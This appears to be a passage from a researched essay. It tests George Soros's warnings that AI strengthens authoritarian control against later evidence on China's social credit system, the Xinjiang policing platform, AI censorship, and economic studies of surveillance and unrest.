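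At Davos in January 2020, Soros grouped Xi with Narendra Modi of India, Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil and Trump as autocratic rulers, according to *George Soros to start $1 billion university to fight authoritarianism* (Burton, 2020). This time he proposed education as the remedy and pledged $1 billion to an international university network that would teach critical thinking. He also said he thought "a kind of informal mutual assistance" was developing between Trump and Facebook, which extended to the United States his earlier fear of an alliance between repressive states and IT monopolies. If he was right, an elected government could make such a bargain too, and the advantage he had described would not be limited to authoritarian regimes.

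In another Wall Street Journal article, from August 2021, Soros called Xi "the most dangerous enemy of open societies in the world". A passage reproduced by jmbknews in *George Soros Names President Xi 'The Most…* also corrects two weaknesses of the 2019 speech. Soros now said that religious and ethnic minorities suffered far more from Xi's persecution than the Chinese people as a whole. He was also disturbed that "so many" Chinese found social credit attractive, rather than the "some Chinese" he had mentioned earlier, which gave him less reason to count on the public to resist it.

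In May 2022 Soros said at Davos that China and Russia were the greatest threats to open society. He still expected the Chinese elite to restrain Xi, a hope he had based on rumours from Beidaihe in 2019. He suggested that Xi's mistakes, including his strict Covid lockdowns, might cost him a third term as party leader. Xi won the third term that October and filled the top posts with loyalists, which was fairly clear evidence that Soros's hope was misplaced.

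Soros's essay for Project Syndicate in the summer of 2023 was gloomier. *George Soros says A.I. threatens democracies and helps authoritarians* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he ranked AI first among the causes of a world "polycrisis", ahead of climate change and the war in Ukraine. He still claimed that AI helps closed societies and mortally threatens open ones, but he also had new worries. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had made a "big impression" on him by warning that AI would surpass human intelligence within five to twenty years, and Soros expected faked images and disinformation to make the 2024 American election dangerous.

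Soros wrote that he was "instinctively opposed" to AI and did not know how anyone could stop it. He wanted regulation but thought it would have to be enforceable everywhere, since any country that evaded the rules would gain an advantage. He considered such rules unattainable while open and closed societies were in conflict. That may be too pessimistic, because rivals can at least negotiate. In the week of his 2019 speech, China and the United States joined 74 other countries in talks on rules for online trade. Still, his view had changed greatly since that speech, which he ended by imagining a treaty between the two powers.

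## What later evidence says about social credit and AI as a tool of control

The State Council had set 2020 as the deadline for the main parts of the social credit system, so researchers could soon compare Soros's forecast of "total control" with the result. MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, updated in May 2022, is one of the most detailed accounts and draws on about 2,500 national and local documents. Its researchers found a collection of files on whether companies and people obeyed the law, run by 47 institutions whose aims partly conflicted. They found no single score for individuals and did not expect one.

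The social credit system mainly targeted companies, and for individuals it was largely about debt. In the 28 cities Beijing had chosen as models, 70 to 90 per cent of blacklistings came from the courts' list of defaulters. Those cities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5 per cent of their population.

Soros's forecast depended on the state pooling its data, but agencies shared only 10 to 25 per cent of the records in various sectoral blacklists with the central databases, according to a figure that MERICS took from the consultancy Trivium China. Some model cities published their records as spreadsheets or even images. MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's high-tech monitoring programmes and found that officials still made the important decisions.

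The city scores that had alarmed foreign reporters shrank into voluntary reward programmes. Only about 5 per cent of people in Xiamen activated an account, and the central authorities banned punishments for low scores. The government also kept the big technology companies out of the official system because it feared side effects and a public backlash, although several won contracts to build its data platforms. This counts against Soros's description of an alliance between the state and IT monopolies, at least in the programme he chose as his main example.

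The social credit system could still serve repression. It is used to enforce every law and regulation, including those on censorship, and only Communist Party organisations are exempt. In 2020 officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who kept their children out of school to protest against compulsory teaching in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. None of this required AI. The danger in these cases came from vague rules and officials' wide discretion, rather than from an algorithm that sorts everyone by loyalty.

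Since then Beijing has mostly tried to tidy up the system. In March 2025 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a guideline of 23 measures, which called for more sharing of credit records and for penalties that have a legal basis and fit the offence. New rules on "credit repair", the removal of negative records, took effect on 1 April 2026. The law firm CMS explains in *Corporate Reputation in China* that the rules divide a company's offences into three levels. Minor ones stay public for up to three months, general ones for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. A company that has corrected the problem can apply for early removal after a minimum period, and should get an answer within ten working days, or twenty if the case is complex.

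A national social credit law has taken much longer. Officials had a first draft for internal review in December 2020 and published a version for comment in 2022. In January 2026, the page *Social Credit System Development Law* on NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, still listed the law as not enacted.

Nearly eight years after Soros's speech, a Chinese scholar raised a similar worry, still as something that might happen. In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a paper on what happens when governments add AI and predictive algorithms to social ratings. According to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post, Lin accepts that the system is fragmented and that few cities rate their residents' behaviour, but warns that without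 strict limits it could turn from a way of managing risk into a means of behavioural surveillance. The paper's example of current practice is much milder, a platform in Anhui province that finds poor households in need of welfare.

### The Xinjiang policing platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police program in Xinjiang, matched Soros's forecast much better than social credit did. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered a November 2017 copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the platform.

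Officers use the app to record a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, religious practice, car, bank account and relatives, and the platform links this information to the person's identity card number. The platform also draws data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and electricity meters. Some checkpoints collect the identifying numbers of passing phones without notifying the owners.

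The platform alerts officers when someone's behaviour departs from what the authorities consider normal, though most of the behaviour it flags is legal in China. It flags people who drive a car or use a phone registered to somebody else, consume an unusual amount of electricity, leave their home area without permission or stay abroad "too long". It treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the VPNs people use to get around censorship. It can also flag people for their relationships, for example because a relative has a new phone number.

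An officer then investigates, fills in a form and decides whether the police should look further. When a checkpoint identifies a wanted person, the app's source code gives three options: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or make an immediate arrest. One woman told Human Rights Watch that officers found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and that the authorities took him to a political education camp shortly afterwards. According to an internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps and criminally detained another 706.

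The platform is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because its flagging seemed to rest largely on simple rules, such as one telling officers to investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. Facial recognition does help to identify people at checkpoints, and Human Rights Watch, which had no access to the central system, couldn't tell how much it used more advanced algorithms. The platform also took a lot of labour. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households, and one of them complained that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness from working on the platform.

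Human Rights Watch thought that police elsewhere in China were building less intrusive systems on the same basic design, but did not know whether the Xinjiang platform was connected to them. MERICS found that the police systems shared some of social credit's problems with incompatible data, but were advancing faster and with fewer restrictions. It also found that the police and technology companies cooperated closely, so the alliance Soros described was more real in policing than in social credit.

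### Language models, censorship and digital identity

Machine learning has a clearer role in online censorship. Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, explains in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* that platforms such as WeChat and Weibo adopted AI because people could no longer read everything a billion users posted. The software can block a message before anyone sees it. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Putin discussing how long humans might live, and a WeChat user found that a joke they sent a colleague about it never arrived. Law adds that human censors still decide ambiguous cases.

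Large language models could take over some of the work of censors. They can often recognize satire and euphemisms that a filter based on a list of keywords would miss. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to find sensitive material, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. TechCrunch could not establish who had built the dataset. The leak shows that somebody was developing such a censor, but not how widely anyone used it.

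American AI companies have supplied more evidence by reporting on their own users. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose owners had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in the West, apparently for Chinese security services. That October it described a user with likely government links who had wanted help planning a system to warn police about travel by Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) covers a similar case from September 2026, when Anthropic said it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation misusing its Claude models. These companies can see what a user requests, but usually not whether anyone uses the result. They also can't see what Chinese officials do with Chinese models, which is presumably most of the activity.

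In 2025 China introduced an Internet ID, a certificate from the Ministry of Public Security that people can use to log in to apps. Most recently, on 13 November 2026, the internet regulator and ten other bodies issued rules for another digital identity, which will take effect on 1 March 2027. An operator authorised by the regulator will keep the identity on a blockchain, a shared record whose entries are very hard to erase. The rules encourage people to use the identity for taxes, transport, customs and digital currency.

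Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an advocacy group, warned in December 2026 that a permanent identifier used across services could make it far easier for officials to connect a person's finances, movements and online activity. Using it is officially voluntary, and the rules create no score. But it would remove one of the obstacles that kept social credit fragmented and bring the central database Soros expected somewhat closer.

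### Does AI favour autocracies?

None of this shows that the tools keep a regime in power. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure whether they do. It combines news-based records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 identified as public security contracts with makers of facial-recognition AI.

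Unrest led the police to buy more of the technology. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases work, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather, which police can't control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a protest also happens in a particular place. The economists compared how strongly weather that usually goes with unrest affected protest in places with more and less police AI. An increase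 of one standard deviation in police AI weakened the effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together weakened it by about half. AI that banks, schools and hospitals bought made no clear difference, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to well-run or technologically advanced local governments.

This supports Soros, but the central estimate is not very firm. It is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in some versions of the analysis but only at the 10 per cent level in others. Although the weather is random, the police's earlier purchases were not, so some other difference between the places could explain part of the result. The data would also look much the same if police with more AI were better at keeping protests out of the news. The economists think this unlikely because censors have generally left local unrest alone. They also don't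 think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

The second half of the study suggests how state favour could help national champions catch up with foreign rivals, which Soros had only asserted. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49 per cent, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for commercial customers. The likely reasons for these gains are money and access to government data.

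The same four economists studied the exports in a 2023 working paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. The purchases also tended to coincide with a decline in the buyer's institutions. Soros lacked this evidence when he warned that repressive regimes would learn from each other. The paper doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a ruler who is already becoming more repressive might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time.

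Democracies buy these tools too. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the political scientist Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. The gap may partly reflect wealth, since rich countries can afford more technology of every kind, and the figures don't show how governments use it.

The legal limits differ much more. Since February 2025 European Union law has banned social scoring and restricted police use of live facial recognition, with exceptions for serious crimes. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom police had found with the help of Moscow metro cameras after a one-man protest, but Russia had already withdrawn from the court's jurisdiction. *AI-tocracy* covers only China, so it can't show whether autocracies have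 a built-in advantage, which would require them to gain more from facial recognition than democracies do.

### The case that AI misleads autocrats

Some political scientists think AI may harm the rulers who rely on it. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that it can reinforce an autocrat's ideology at the expense of an accurate view of the world. A ruler without a free press or real elections has few ways to discover mistakes, and an algorithm trained on data shaped by censors and frightened officials will tend to confirm what the ruler already believes. The argument is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how often this happens.

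Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, has tested part of Soros's warning. He started with ten million Weibo posts and a real Chinese company's model for judging political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). He found that AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased. People who fear punishment avoid sensitive subjects or write in code, so the AI has fewer honest examples to learn from. In a later version of the work, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he calls this the "authoritarian data problem". He argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more data and computing power won't solve it. Governments could add posts from freer platforms such as X, but Law reports that in simulations, this didn't make up for the loss, partly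 because Chinese users have their own slang.

Yang's findings can be reconciled with those of Beraja and colleagues because censorship and facial recognition are different tasks. A censor has to understand what people mean, which they can hide. A facial-recognition system only has to match images of faces, and people who keep their opinions to themselves still have to show their faces at a checkpoint. Yang's experiment is therefore good evidence about censorship but not about facial recognition. Large language models may also reduce the problem he found, because they learn from text from around the world before anyone trains them to censor.

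A newer objection applies to any program that looks for unknown opponents. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of them, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Making the system less sensitive would flag fewer innocent people but miss more threats. A better model would reduce the errors without removing this trade-off. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect.

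The arithmetic is right, but the political conclusion holds only if false alarms harm the regime. In Xinjiang the government seems to have accepted them. Official documents there told officers to take everyone who "ought to be taken", and the authorities detained huge numbers of people on very weak grounds. False alarms are much less of a problem for a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent members of a minority.

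The argument works better for the population as a whole. During the pandemic, officials used health codes on people's phones to control who could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them protesting about their frozen savings, which caused a national scandal. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper against the Covid lockdowns. China's surveillance did not prevent the protests, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though police later detained some participants. Anastasopoulos and Lian reason from cases like these, which show that surveillance can fail but not how often it succeeds, because the protests it prevents leave little trace.

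Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026) added that a regime still needs people to act on what its cameras record, and that they can shirk, disobey or change sides. *AI-tocracy* found that a year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks. AI may therefore reduce the number of people whose loyalty a regime has to worry about, although it still needs officers to make arrests. It is less clear that AI saves money. Law cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget, and found no clear sign that AI had reduced the cost since.
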